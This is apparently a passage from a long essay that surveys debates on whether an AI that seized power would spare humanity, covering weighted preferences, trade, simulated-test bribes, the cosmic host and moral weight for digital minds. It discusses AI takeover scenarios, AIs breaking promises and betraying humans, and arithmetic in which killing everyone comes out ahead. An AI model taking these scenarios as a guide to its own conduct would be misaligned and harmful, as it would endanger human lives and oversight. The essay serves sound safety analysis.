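The calculation assumes that leaving Earth its sunlight fully satisfies the system's preference for human survival, so giving humans more would achieve nothing. Suppose instead that the system wanted unlimited amounts of both human happiness and paperclips, with weight w on happiness. If it gave humans a share s of its resources, its score would be ws + (1 − w)(1 − s). Whenever w is below one half, that score is highest when s is zero. So a system that cared a millionth as much about people as about paperclips would give people nothing, rather than a millionth of its resources. A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*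 compares this to someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending one per cent of the grocery money on apples.

Even a system that puts some value on human survival may let humans die if that value doesn't grow with its opportunities. Another of Greenblatt's readers imagines a system that loses one point for every living human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses as it likes. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid doing so. It would certainly let Earth have some sunlight. But if keeping Earth livable delayed its expansion and lost it a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, it would let everyone die, even though that galaxy might be only a billionth of what it could reach.

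Greenblatt replies that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large the total. He thinks that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. One critic objects that this is a human insensitivity to scale, which an advanced mind would be unlikely to share. I don't think either side has shown whether a superintelligence would share it, and the argument that humans would survive because sparing them takes few resources depends on the answer. A system that cared only about how matter ends up arranged across the universe, with no limit on how much it wanted, would have no special reason to leave humans the matter they occupy.

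### Concern that nobody planned

A machine could pick up some concern for humans without anyone designing that concern into it. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it by people who care about others, and companies then train them to be helpful and avoid harm. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) points out that a model already understands helpfulness and honesty before most of this training begins. The training is therefore more likely to give it motives based on those ideas. Our ancestors, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have made them want it.

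Christiano also argues that minds are messy. If a system has a great many loosely related preferences, there are many chances for at least a trillionth of them to favour the weaker beings around it. Humans are our one example of a highly intelligent species, and he estimates that we would give well over a millionth of our resources to protecting what weaker creatures want. He finds it hard to see how anyone could be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind than that.

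Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to several accidents: our ancestors traded favours, lived among allies, and understood other people partly by feeling what they felt. Christiano replies that if there are that many separate routes to kindness, it probably isn't rare. He is more impressed by the argument that evolution mostly stopped shaping humans before they became clever enough to do without kind instincts, whereas companies keep training AIs as they become more capable. But this would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in training, and companies mostly reward AIs for appearing kind.

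Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that a system with a large, messy mix of preferences is dangerous because at least one of them will probably be open-ended, meaning the system can always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy. One could object that the same mix would also include a kind preference. Their best answer is that a preference can be open-ended in countless ways, but very few of the ways to care about something human would keep people alive and well.

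Soares thinks making a superintelligence care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, because even slight concern must be for the right thing. A system learns to value whatever went along with reward in training, and a powerful system can produce one without the other. Humans, for example, evolved a taste for sugar and fat when those were signs of nourishing food, but now they make ice cream, which satisfies that taste without being especially nourishing. A system trained to please its users might fill a computer with crude simulated people who say "amazing work" all day, an outcome one of Greenblatt's readers expects to be typical.

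Carlsmith accepts that if a system pursues slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it can, the result will probably be worthless to humans. In familiar situations, pursuing the wrong goal may lead to much the same actions as pursuing the right one. But a superintelligence can search through far stranger possibilities, and the world that scores highest on the wrong goal may contain nothing people value. One exception he discusses is a system that cares how things go by other beings' own standards, though he allows that this kind of niceness may be hard to get exactly right.

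Carlsmith would rather not depend on an AI system's long-term goals at all. A picture classifier with an odd concept of a cat can still recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs, but finding the most catlike image possible would test that concept much more severely. Carlsmith thinks refusing to seize power is more like recognising cats. If so, a machine with strange motives could still be safe, provided it reliably refused and people limited its opportunities.

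This could well work for AIs of intermediate ability, which are Carlsmith's main concern. He criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for assuming that taking over the world would have practically no downside for an AI, so that even a slight ambition would be enough to make it try. That assumption is much more reasonable for a superintelligence, and Carlsmith says that relying on one with alien motives would be extremely dangerous.

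### A better version of humanity

A system might value humanity and still prefer an altered copy of it. In his debate with Christiano, Soares observes that people who wanted to preserve nature might make deep changes to it, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. A machine that treated us the same way might end up with something that only resembles humanity. Soares also says he might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understand friendship.

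Giving humanity more weight would not stop a system from replacing the people alive now. A system that gave humanity a tenth of its total weight would have over 200 million times the concern needed to leave Earth its sunlight, but it would still replace everyone if it thought the replacements were better humans and required no more resources.

Christiano replies that people who want to help someone usually check whether that person likes the help. They would notice that the beneficiaries didn't want to be murdered, and would try something else. He thinks some utilitarians might go ahead anyway, but most people would not.

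Soares then suggests that people might accept every change and still end up with a future they would have rejected at the start. He compares this to letting teenagers commit themselves permanently to whatever philosophy they hold at the time. That is a real danger, but it is different from killing everyone, and Christiano points out that a system can recognize that people would rather live without working out their ideal wishes.

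Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubts that concern for existing creatures would survive enough reflection. He suspects that he would eventually give no special consideration to beings who happened to be alive in 2022. Greenblatt thinks most people would still protect existing humans who wanted to live. If Habryka is right about reflective minds in general, making a superintelligence more reflective could make it more dangerous to us.

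A commenter on Soares's post describes a kind of concern that would avoid the problem. An AI that had absorbed human norms might respect the boundaries of whatever beings were already alive. It would have no urge to create humans if there were none, and it would treat a race of octopus people just as well. It wouldn't remove us just because it could create something better, since it would be following a rule about how to treat those who exist.

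### Stronger preferences about the same people

Concern for humans would also have to compete with anything else the system wanted to do with them or their planet. People care a little about cows but still eat them. Suppose a system gave human survival one millionth of the total weight across its goals, and gave turning Earth into a data centre two millionths. It would build the data centre, even though the weight on human survival is far above the sunlight threshold.

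Christiano lists this data centre among the preferences that could lead an AI to kill humans, along with impatience to colonise space and dislike of people. His argument that sparing humans would take few resources addresses only the idea that an AI would kill them for their resources. One of Greenblatt's critics adds that a system might want to make Earth as beautiful or as law-abiding as possible, or fill it with rewarding work for a personal assistant. If a tiny concern for humans would affect what an AI does, tiny preferences like these would too.

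Greenblatt answers that a system could often satisfy both preferences by moving people elsewhere before it rebuilt the planet. Only a preference that conflicted with human life would rule out this solution, and he thinks such preferences are unlikely. Because humans are prominent in training, an AI might well acquire odd desires about them, but he expects that on reflection it would care about something less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

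The comparison with cows is a little misleading as an argument about survival. Farmers keep huge numbers of cows because people want meat and milk, and Soares thinks the cow population could collapse once people learn to make meat without cows. Humans would probably stop being useful to a superintelligence too, as the power-station workers in the earlier example would once robots could do their jobs.

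### Competition between AIs

Several superintelligences might share the world after a takeover, each designing successors. Those that spent nothing on humans could grow a little faster, so concern for humans might gradually disappear. Suppose the first generation gives human survival a weight of one in a million, and each new generation gives it 10 per cent less than the one before. After n generations the weight is 10<sup>−6</sup> × 0.9<sup>n</sup>. The weight falls to the sunlight threshold after about 73 generations, and the 74th would let Earth freeze. Starting with a thousand times as much concern would delay this by only about 66 generations. That might not be long if AIs redesign themselves every few days.

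The 10 per cent figure is invented, and competition over sunlight alone would not produce a rate close to it. If growth in each generation depended on income, a group of AIs that gave up 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income would grow more slowly by about that fraction. It would take roughly 1.5 billion generations to fall to half the size of an otherwise identical rival. Concern could fade as quickly as in the example only for some other reason, such as careless copying, or designers deliberately removing every motive that didn't help them win.

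An AI could lose much more by sparing people if it were at war with other AIs. A delay of a few days to spare them would hardly affect how much all the AIs together eventually own, but it could decide which AI owns it. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Greenblatt adds that if rivals were heating the planet and nobody could stop them, an AI that wanted to save humans might have to build enormous shelters while competing with those rivals. Devoting a billionth of its resources to humans would not be enough to build them.

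He is fairly optimistic that AIs would reach an agreement before things went that far. He also argues that competition needn't eliminate kind AIs, since one that cared mainly about long-run power could do whatever it took to win and be kind afterwards. That might preserve its concern for humans, but people would still have to survive until the fighting ended.

### The odds they give

The participants were all guessing what would happen if AIs with goals their developers never intended took power. Christiano put the chance that billions would die at around 50 per cent. In another comment on the same post, Greenblatt gave a 50 per cent chance that such AIs would kill more than 99 per cent of people and, if they did, a two-thirds chance that they would kill everyone. Asked why his first figure was so high, he said he felt closer to one third that day. He later edited the comment to say that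 mass death now seemed notably less likely, with a 40 per cent chance that more than half of all people would die and a 20 per cent chance that more than 99 per cent would.

His 2025 estimate for Redwood Research begins with an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, locked in a race, or never get round to such a minor priority. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger concern and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at a 15 per cent chance that industrial expansion causes extinction. Hostile preferences add 4 points and the takeover itself adds 5, for a total of about 25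 per cent. He expects around a third of people to die even if humanity survives, which brings the expected death toll to about half of everyone now alive.

Much of this depends on the 85 per cent figure. The reader who expects simulated people saying "amazing work" reasons similarly but gives only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AIs would have any reason to care, and only about 1 per cent to concern left over from training. None of these figures was measured.

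Soares and Yudkowsky remain much more pessimistic. In an online answer accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to keep people alive. They add that the title doesn't express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison. In his earlier debate with Christiano, Soares was unsure whether he was more than 90 per cent confident that an AI's concern would not leave existing people alive. By the end, he was somewhat more open to the idea that an AI would keep people and warp them.

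Some of the disagreement is about what counts as death. Soares doesn't count being replaced by an improved facsimile as survival. Greenblatt counts someone as dead if an AI makes them into a very different person without their informed consent, but not if they willingly become a digital copy. He also says lowering the expected share of deaths from 90 per cent to 25 per cent probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much, because humans would have lost control of their future either way.

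## Reasons to spare humans without caring about them

An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them because it expects somebody to reward it for doing so, a possibility Greenblatt included in his 85 per cent. Human survival would then be an instrumental goal, like the health of the power-station workers in the earlier example. The AI would protect people only while this served its purpose, and only as many as the purpose required, so needing a thousand technicians would give it no reason to keep eight billion people alive.

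Some reasons to spare humans might last a very long time. A superintelligence can replace human technicians with robots, but it may never be able to rule out that something stronger is watching how it behaves.

### Trade

A person can gain from trading with someone who is worse at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because it gives her more time to operate. Similarly, a superintelligence might pay humans to do some work that it could do better itself.

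But the secretary's work has to be worth at least what it costs to keep him. Soares notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses could still pull carts after the invention of the car, yet their numbers fell dramatically. Most of the remaining horses are kept because people like them. Soares thinks an AI would stop trading with humans once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that works without payment.

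A commenter on the same post objects that sparing people would take so few of a superintelligence's resources that even a slight value for trade or science might be enough. This argument is weaker for trade than for slight concern, because human work would have to be worth more to the system than the best alternative use of the same land and energy, however small a share of its resources they are.

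People might instead make a deal with the AI before it takes over, while they still control something it needs. They could agree to release it in return for a share of the universe. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish it for breaking the deal.

Some theories of rational choice recommend keeping a promise even after the other side has done its part, if the other side would have done it only for someone who was going to keep the promise. Soares also argued in 2022 that an AI would lose nothing by betraying humans who can't tell a faithful AI from a treacherous one, because they would release it either way. If they could read its mind well enough to tell the difference, he thinks they could probably build a safe AI and wouldn't need the bargain.

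He finds another kind of trade more plausible, in which the AI stores scans of human brains and sells them to aliens. The AI wouldn't need to keep the humans' bodies alive, and what happened to the scanned people after the sale would depend on why the aliens wanted them.

### Knowledge that might be lost

Van Belle's insurance principle, which favours preserving a variety of species, gives a reason to keep humans even if they do no useful work. He thinks this reason would matter most if a machine without a biological body could not fully reproduce some human experiences, such as falling in love or enjoying a meal. Extinction is irreversible, so a cautious system might preserve humans before it knew how they could be useful.

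This is a sensible reason for keeping some humans, but it doesn't support keeping many, since the ten-millionth person would add very little to what the system could learn from the first million. Van Belle himself says the quality and intensity of our experiences would count, not their quantity. The argument also depends on the machine never learning to recreate those experiences, which is a guess about technology that doesn't exist yet.

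Even if a superintelligence found humans valuable, it might not treat them well. Van Belle points out that people have valued sperm whales for ambergris and rhinoceroses for their horns. Similarly, a system interested in heartbreak might deliberately cause people a lot of it.

### The golden rule toward successors

According to Van Belle's principle of "recurprocity", a superintelligence may treat humans well because it hopes its own, stronger successor will treat it well. Sparing humans is worthwhile if r × b is greater than c, where c is what the system loses by sparing them, b is what it would lose if its successor destroyed it, and r is how much its own kindness raises the chance that the successor will be kind. If c is a billionth of b, r only has to be greater than one in a billion.

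So even a very weak link between how the system treats humans and how its successor treats it would be enough, but there has to be one, because hoping for kindness doesn't make it more likely. The successor might follow the system's example, but it is hard to see why it would. People don't consider how a pig treated mice when they decide whether to eat it. A system that designs its own successor would also do much better to build in the kindness directly. And if the successor shares its goals, the system may not mind being replaced.

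Similar reasoning is a better candidate for the link. If the successor will face the same choice about its predecessor and think about it in much the same way, the system's own decision is evidence about what the successor will decide. This argument fails if some system knows that nothing stronger will ever follow it, because that system has no reason to be merciful. The one before it can foresee this and so has no reason either, and so on back to the first. The golden rule therefore works best among systems that can never be sure they are the last.

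A superintelligence might also spare humans in case an outside judge is testing it. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* describes simulations that test how strong agents treat weak ones. A superintelligence might object that it can prove humans never had a chance of controlling the universe, and so could not be running the test. The post argues that it could not fully trust this proof, because the testers could edit the minds inside the simulation so that false mathematics looked correct to them.

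### A test the AI cannot rule out

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives the most detailed proposal for such a test. If humans build a superintelligence that shares their values and then settle a large part of the universe, they could use a small share of their resources to simulate civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations would be detailed enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. When an AI seized power in one of them, the humans outside would watch what it did.

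To pass, the AI has to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it passes, the humans give it ten planets in the real universe; otherwise, the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over in the real world can't tell whether it is in one of these tests. Suppose it wants as many planets as possible and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is being tested. Sparing humans costs it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if the world is a test:

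- Expected gain: 0.2 × 10 = 2 planets
- Expected loss: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 planets

The superintelligence can expect to come out 1.2 planets ahead by sparing humans. At a 5 per cent chance, it would expect to gain 0.5 planets and lose 0.95, so it would not spare them. It breaks even at a chance of one in eleven.

In Matolcsi's proposal, the AI has to rewrite itself to spare humans before it becomes clever enough to work out whether the world is real. Later, as it spreads through a universe that looks far too large for anyone to have simulated, it will become more and more confident that nobody is testing it. By then it will already have bound itself, so it would keep sparing humans even though its original reason had gone. Matolcsi acknowledges that an AI would have to more or less solve the alignment problem for itself to make such a change reliably.

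The AI's main loss from sparing Earth may be delay, rather than the planet counted in the earlier estimates. Matolcsi calculates that waiting a year would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the resources it could ever reach. That is far more than ten planets, so the reward for sparing Earth would have to grow too. He thinks enough people would support spending one part in ten million of humanity's future wealth on it, which would keep the reward at ten times the loss.

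### How likely are the humans who would pay?

Soares had criticized weaker versions of this idea in 2022. He saw no particular reason why simulators would reward an AI for being nice to humans rather than for pursuing its own goals well or filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of humans have an obvious reason to simulate Earth at this moment in its history, and that the AI could guess this. He says he wrote the post mainly so that a future AI would find it and take it as evidence. *Epistle to the Successor* is also written for an AI to read. It gives the AI self-interested reasons not to replace humanity, but concedes that the AI may be able to refute them.

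Soares also argued that an AI would recognise the real world, partly because reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation humans could run. This argument is persuasive if today's humans run the simulation, but much less so if a civilisation that controls galaxies does. He added that a rational AI would ignore threats, since giving in to them invites more. Matolcsi's proposal avoids this objection by offering a reward and promising not to torture or punish an AI that refuses.

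The disagreement about probability is harder to settle. If an AI adds up the paperclips in every possible world, weighting each world properly, the number of simulations doesn't matter, because a million simulations that each give the AI ten planets add up to the same as one that gives it ten million. Matolcsi accepts this and wants many simulations only in case the AI reasons less carefully. For the careful AI, let q be the share of worlds in which humans succeed, f the fraction of their resources they give the AI in those worlds, and c the fraction the AI gives up in the worlds where it wins. The deal is good for the AI if qf is greater than (1 − q)c.

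If c were one part in 100 million and q were 10 per cent, humans would have to give up about nine parts in 100 million of what they owned. If q were instead one in a billion, they would have to give up ten times what they owned.

Soares thinks q may be far lower than that. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, chance events split the world into branches. A person who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance might mean that 20 per cent of the branches from today turn out well, or might only be unsure whether nearly all turn out well or nearly all turn out badly. If humans are 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, they succeed in about one branch in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and Soares says the humans in those branches would struggle to buy a single star for the humans in the others.

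Matolcsi answers that the rescuers could come from a history that diverged from ours 200 years ago rather than today, or from any civilisation similar enough to have the same idea. This makes q larger, but it also gives the rescuers many more doomed worlds to save and less reason to care about ours.

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares also argued that distant rescuers couldn't work out which of countless imaginable civilisations had existed, and so would waste nearly all their resources. Matolcsi proposed a bet, and while they were settling its terms he persuaded Soares that this argument was wrong, because an advanced civilisation could look for a young species in its own region that was about to build a dangerous AI. Soares still thinks such a rescue amounts to the AI selling humans to aliens. The aliens could introduce themselves, buy the humans from the AI for one star and give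 the humans another, instead of hiding and paying the AI two stars for giving one to the humans. He expects the result to be weird rather than nice.

Another commenter on the post asks whether the victorious AI could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self that killing humans is safe. Matolcsi answers that providing the reward takes the most resources, and that an AI that values all planets equally wouldn't give up ten to save one, whereas many humans would give up ten to save Earth.

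It is less clear that the humans would still want to hand over the planets once they were safe. One commenter compares Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi knows he may later prefer to keep the planets, so he wants to commit himself now. But nobody knows how to make such a commitment binding, so the AI would have to guess whether he kept it.

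### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024) generalises the idea that something stronger may be watching. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, he argues that the cosmos probably already contains beings more powerful than humans. They might be alien civilisations, superintelligences, whoever is simulating us, or gods. He calls them the cosmic host, and suggests that they may have norms, as countries and social clubs do.

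The host could influence a superintelligence on Earth without ever reaching it. Suppose the superintelligence cares about what happens in some distant place that the host controls. If the host can predict how the superintelligence behaves on Earth, it can treat that place better or worse accordingly. A superintelligence that understands this has a selfish reason to follow the norms.

Bostrom thinks a newcomer should be modest and cooperative, like a guest who follows the house rules even when they seem odd. It could probably use some of its resources as it liked, but it shouldn't insist on its own idea of a fair division. The host might assign one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy.

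A superintelligence could be an excellent cosmic citizen and still kill everyone on Earth. Bostrom doesn't claim that the host's norms protect weaker species, and humans would do badly if votes were allocated by energy. He also warns that caring only about humans and other life on Earth may itself be objectionable. He considers a host made up mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control. If such AIs tend to end up with the same goal, the host might prefer that humans fail to align their own AIs. If the AIs' goals conflict, the host might prefer that humans succeed, because human values are easier to satisfy with limited resources.

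*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what aliens and advanced AIs want and whether they would come to think alike. Without those assumptions, a superintelligence could believe in the host and still not know what it was supposed to do.

### Who or what would survive

The table gives the most likely result if a superintelligence found each reason convincing and had no other reason to spare anyone.

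| Reason | What would probably survive | When the protection would end |
|---|---|---|
| Trade in work | People whose work is worth more than their keep | When machines do the work more cheaply |
| Sale to aliens | Brain scans | At the sale, when the buyers take over |
| Knowledge | A varied sample of humans, and perhaps of other species | When the system has learned or can recreate what it wanted |
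| Golden rule | Humans and other weaker beings, as well treated as the system hopes to be | When it is sure that nothing stronger will follow |
| Simulated test | Humanity on Earth, apart from those who died in the takeover | After a billion years or more, if the commitment holds |
| Cosmic norms | Anything from everyone to no one | When the norms change, or nobody seems to enforce them |

The simulated test protects the most people, but an AI might still accept a smaller reward instead of sparing everyone. Matolcsi would reduce the reward, counted in planets, in proportion to the number of people killed in the takeover. That might not stop an AI racing a rival from using nuclear weapons if it thought they would help it win. He would also still give two planets to an AI that found it necessary to kill everyone but kept their minds running as software. If running the software took almost no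 resources, an AI that put the chance of a test below one in nine would do better to kill everyone and keep their minds running for two planets than to spare Earth for ten.

Whether other species survived would mostly depend on what humans needed. People living freely on Earth need crops and breathable air, so a superintelligence that spared them because it might be in a simulated test would have to preserve at least part of the biosphere. A system that wanted only knowledge could keep frozen seeds and tissue samples instead. Unlike James Lovelock's claim that machines would need the biosphere, none of these arguments gives a superintelligence a use for the living planet as a whole.

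## Concern for all sentient beings, and where humans would stand in it

An AI that spares people because it expects a reward will stop sparing them when it no longer expects one. Developers might therefore try to make concern for others one of a superintelligence's final goals. They would then have to decide whom it should care about. Humans are the obvious choice, since humans are building it, but some people think it should care about every being that can feel.

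The moral case for concern for all sentient beings is that if pain is bad because of how it feels, it is bad in a pig as well as in a person. *Moral Alignment*, a post from 2025, warns that an AI could serve humans faithfully and do nothing about factory farms or the suffering of shrimp, because many humans don't seem to care much about either. The post discusses a proposal by Ronen Bar, who wants developers to explicitly aim for AI that is good for all sentient beings.

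A reader of the post also makes a self-interested case for caring about all sentient beings, arguing that "humanity" may not stay a clear category. People might alter themselves until they become several species, or whoever controls the AI might decide that certain people don't count. Concern for anyone who can feel would cover them all, but other sentient beings' interests could still outweigh theirs.

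### Sutskever's proposal

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies should aspire to build an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". He thinks this may be easier than building one that cares about humans alone, because the AI will itself be sentient. He compares the AI's concern for other sentient beings to people's empathy for animals. He thinks we feel that empathy because our brains model others with the same circuit they use to model ourselves, since that is the most efficient way.

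Each step is open to doubt. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be sentient. Even if it modelled others as it models itself, it could use an accurate model of someone's pain to hurt them as well as to help them. If empathy depends on resemblance, an AI should empathize most with other AIs.

*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports a result that fits this last worry. The researchers altered language models internally, once by weakening the effects of safety training and once by steering the models towards claiming to be conscious. Both changes led the models to attribute more mind to other things. Their ratings rose furthest above human levels for chatbots and other technology, and least for animals. Attributing a mind to something is different from caring about it, but if care follows the same pattern, animals would rank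 far behind machines.

Patel also objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, trillions and then quadrillions of them, so care for sentient life may be the wrong target if the goal is for humans to stay in control. Sutskever agreed that it might not be the best criterion, but he still wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he didn't know how to do it. He also warned that people might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful system cared single-mindedly for sentient life.

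### Doing what people would want

Sutskever's proposal specifies whom the AI should care about, but not what it should do for them. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggests a way to work that out. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request, but he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. A superintelligence could apply the same idea to everyone by predicting what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and acting where those wishes agree.

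Agreement here depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people might block a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to be cautious about acting on a positive wish and quick to heed an objection, although he began revising these rules before he finished the paper.

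The proposal is meant to stop programmers from imposing their own morality on everyone else. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence around their values, they would have programmed it to value glorious death in combat.

Only people alive today would have their wishes extrapolated in this way. Arbital gives several reasons for leaving out other mammals. We might be wrong to think they matter. If they do matter, our own extrapolated wishes will protect them anyway. Their extrapolated wishes might be horrible. Animals could outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule as god-emperors over other animals that suffer.

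Arbital admits that these reasons would equally allow the programmers to leave out the rest of humanity. It therefore relies mostly on the political argument that humans can withdraw their support or fight over the project, and other mammals can't. People who care about animals can use some of their own influence to protect them. Even a small minority should succeed, since few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence.

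### Including everyone who can feel

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, thinks animals need more than this. He imagines a superintelligence that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose lab built it. The executive might, on reflection, care about everybody equally, but nobody else would want to depend on that. Yudkowsky's proposal would make animals depend on humans in the same way, and humans have treated animals much worse than most executives treat other people.

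Moret's alternative is Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The superintelligence would aim for what all sentient beings would agree they wanted if they had much longer to think in better circumstances. For example, it would model a squirrel's mind, give the model more knowledge and reasoning ability, and use it to work out what the squirrel would want with those abilities. Those wants would count alongside everyone else's, as would those of any other being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

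His main reason is the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. People who enjoy nature might spread wild animals to other planets, where most of them could lead miserable lives. A system that took this view of wild animals would clash with people who want to protect ecosystems. Digital minds might be in even more danger, because they are easy to copy and it may be hard to tell whether they are suffering. If the system has to count their wishes as soon as they exist, it has a strong reason to stop their suffering.

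Moret warns that a badly designed version, told to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted, could create vast numbers of digital minds with trivial wishes and then satisfy those wishes. He proposes that it instead act at each moment on the wishes of those who already exist. Knowing that any new minds would also get a say, they would be careful about which ones to create.

This protects humans less than it seems to, because most existing sentient beings aren't human. If insects can feel, human wishes would be a tiny share of the total from the start. Companies might also have created trillions of digital minds before the scheme took effect.

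Moret accepts that most people would probably vote against his proposal, but he replies that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to be represented, and that a superintelligence would affect animals too. Yudkowsky wants to include young children and uncontacted tribes, partly because ignoring powerless people would be unfair. Moret asks why it is any fairer to ignore powerless animals.

The question is even harder for some digital minds. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI called Emma, whose mind is much like an ordinary adult's. She can't vote, own property or make contracts, and her developer doesn't let her express political views in case she annoys users. It is hard to see why she should have no say in the future if her users should have one.

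But the consent objection also concerns who chooses the scheme. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) contrasts deriving an AI's principles from moral theory with asking all the people affected. Moret's scheme would give everyone a say, but someone would first have to impose it because of a moral argument that most people reject. Nobody has voted for Yudkowsky's version either, but Moret's, unlike his, could bring about a future that nearly all humans would reject on reflection, if enough other beings wanted it.

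A commenter on *Moral Alignment* says that people include one another because they have to cooperate to get the AI built, not because of moral status, and that animals will be protected if enough of those people care about them. Another commenter replies that real bargaining would give far too much weight to heads of state and employees of AI companies, and would give a share to any AI powerful enough to demand one, whether or not it could feel.

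Moret doubts that anyone should try to carry out his proposal. An AI that valued digital minds but misjudged their suffering might create enormous numbers of miserable ones. Pushing for it could also provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off.

### Eight billion humans and a quadrillion digital minds

Patel's point about numbers is easy to work through. Suppose a superintelligence gives each of 8 billion humans a weight of 1 and each of 10<sup>15</sup> digital minds a weight of one thousandth:

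- Humans: 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 1 = 8 × 10<sup>9</sup>
- Digital minds: 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.001 = 10<sup>12</sup>
- Human share: 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> ÷ (1.008 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or about 0.8 per cent

Even if each human counted a thousand times as much as a digital mind, humanity would have less than a hundredth of the total moral weight. For humans to have half, a digital mind would have to count for only eight millionths as much as a human.

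Having 0.8 per cent of the total weight could be very good for humans or fatal to them, depending on how the system used the weights. If it divided resources in proportion to weight, humans would get 0.8 per cent of the Sun's output, which is about 17 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. If it held a weighted vote, humans would lose whenever the digital minds voted together against them.

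A system that added up gains and losses might also kill everyone. Suppose that clearing humans off the Earth would take 100 units of well-being from each person, as in the flooded valley, and give one unit to each digital mind. The humans would lose 800 billion units. The digital minds' gains would total a trillion units even after being divided by a thousand, so the system would clear the Earth.

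Existing digital minds probably wouldn't gain much from Earth's sunlight, which would add less than a billionth to their energy if they already had the rest of the Sun's. But the system might also count minds that it could create. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, enough to run 1.7 quadrillion new digital minds if each used 100 watts, roughly the power of a human body. Together they would have over 200 times humanity's moral weight.

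As in the valley, the result changes if every being has a right not to be killed for the benefit of others. Humans would then survive however small their share, though they would still lose most other disputes. They would also have to stop killing pigs for food, because pigs would have the same right.

But the right would have to hold even when a very large number of other lives are at stake, which might happen often in a world with a quadrillion minds.

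A similar dispute came up in the comments on *Moral Alignment*. One reader worried that an AI might care so much about shrimp that it would want to eliminate humans. Another replied that killing people who want to live can't be positive for all beings. The first reader took this to assume a rule against harm. Such a rule needs careful wording, because if it forbade making anyone worse off, the AI couldn't close a factory farm without the farmer's agreement.

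### Beings that might matter more than humans

The example assumes that humans count for more than any other being. Moral extension risk is the danger that a superintelligence will use our reasons for ranking humans above animals to rank something else above humans. People often say that humans matter more than mice because we understand more, love more deeply and create art. If a superintelligence accepted this reasoning, it might conclude that a being as far above us in these respects as we are above mice would matter far more than we do.

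If no such beings existed, the system could build some, and it might regard any human use of land or energy as a waste. Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem, because the system would still choose to save a child over a dog.

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel describes three ways in which a being might matter more than a human. It might have much more of something that already matters, such as happiness or rationality. It might have a valuable capacity that we can't even imagine, just as a sea turtle can't understand cryptocurrency. Or it might be impossible to count as one individual. If a mind can split into a hundred copies and later merge, it is unclear whether it should count as one person, a hundred, or something in between.

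Having more happiness or rationality may not entitle a being to more consideration. We don't think people who feel intense joy and sorrow deserve more consideration than calm people, or that more rational people deserve more than less rational ones. Schwitzgebel suggests that everyone above a certain threshold may have equal status, in which case superhumans would be our equals. He allows that a big enough difference might still amount to a difference in kind, or lead us to give superhumans more weight in practice.

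Equal status wouldn't protect humans from a system that wanted as many beings above the threshold as possible, because the system could replace us with whichever qualifying minds took the least energy to run. One objection is that killing a person to make room for a new being takes everything from that person, while no one is deprived if the new being is never created. A system that accepted this objection would have much less reason to replace anyone, however impressive the replacements.

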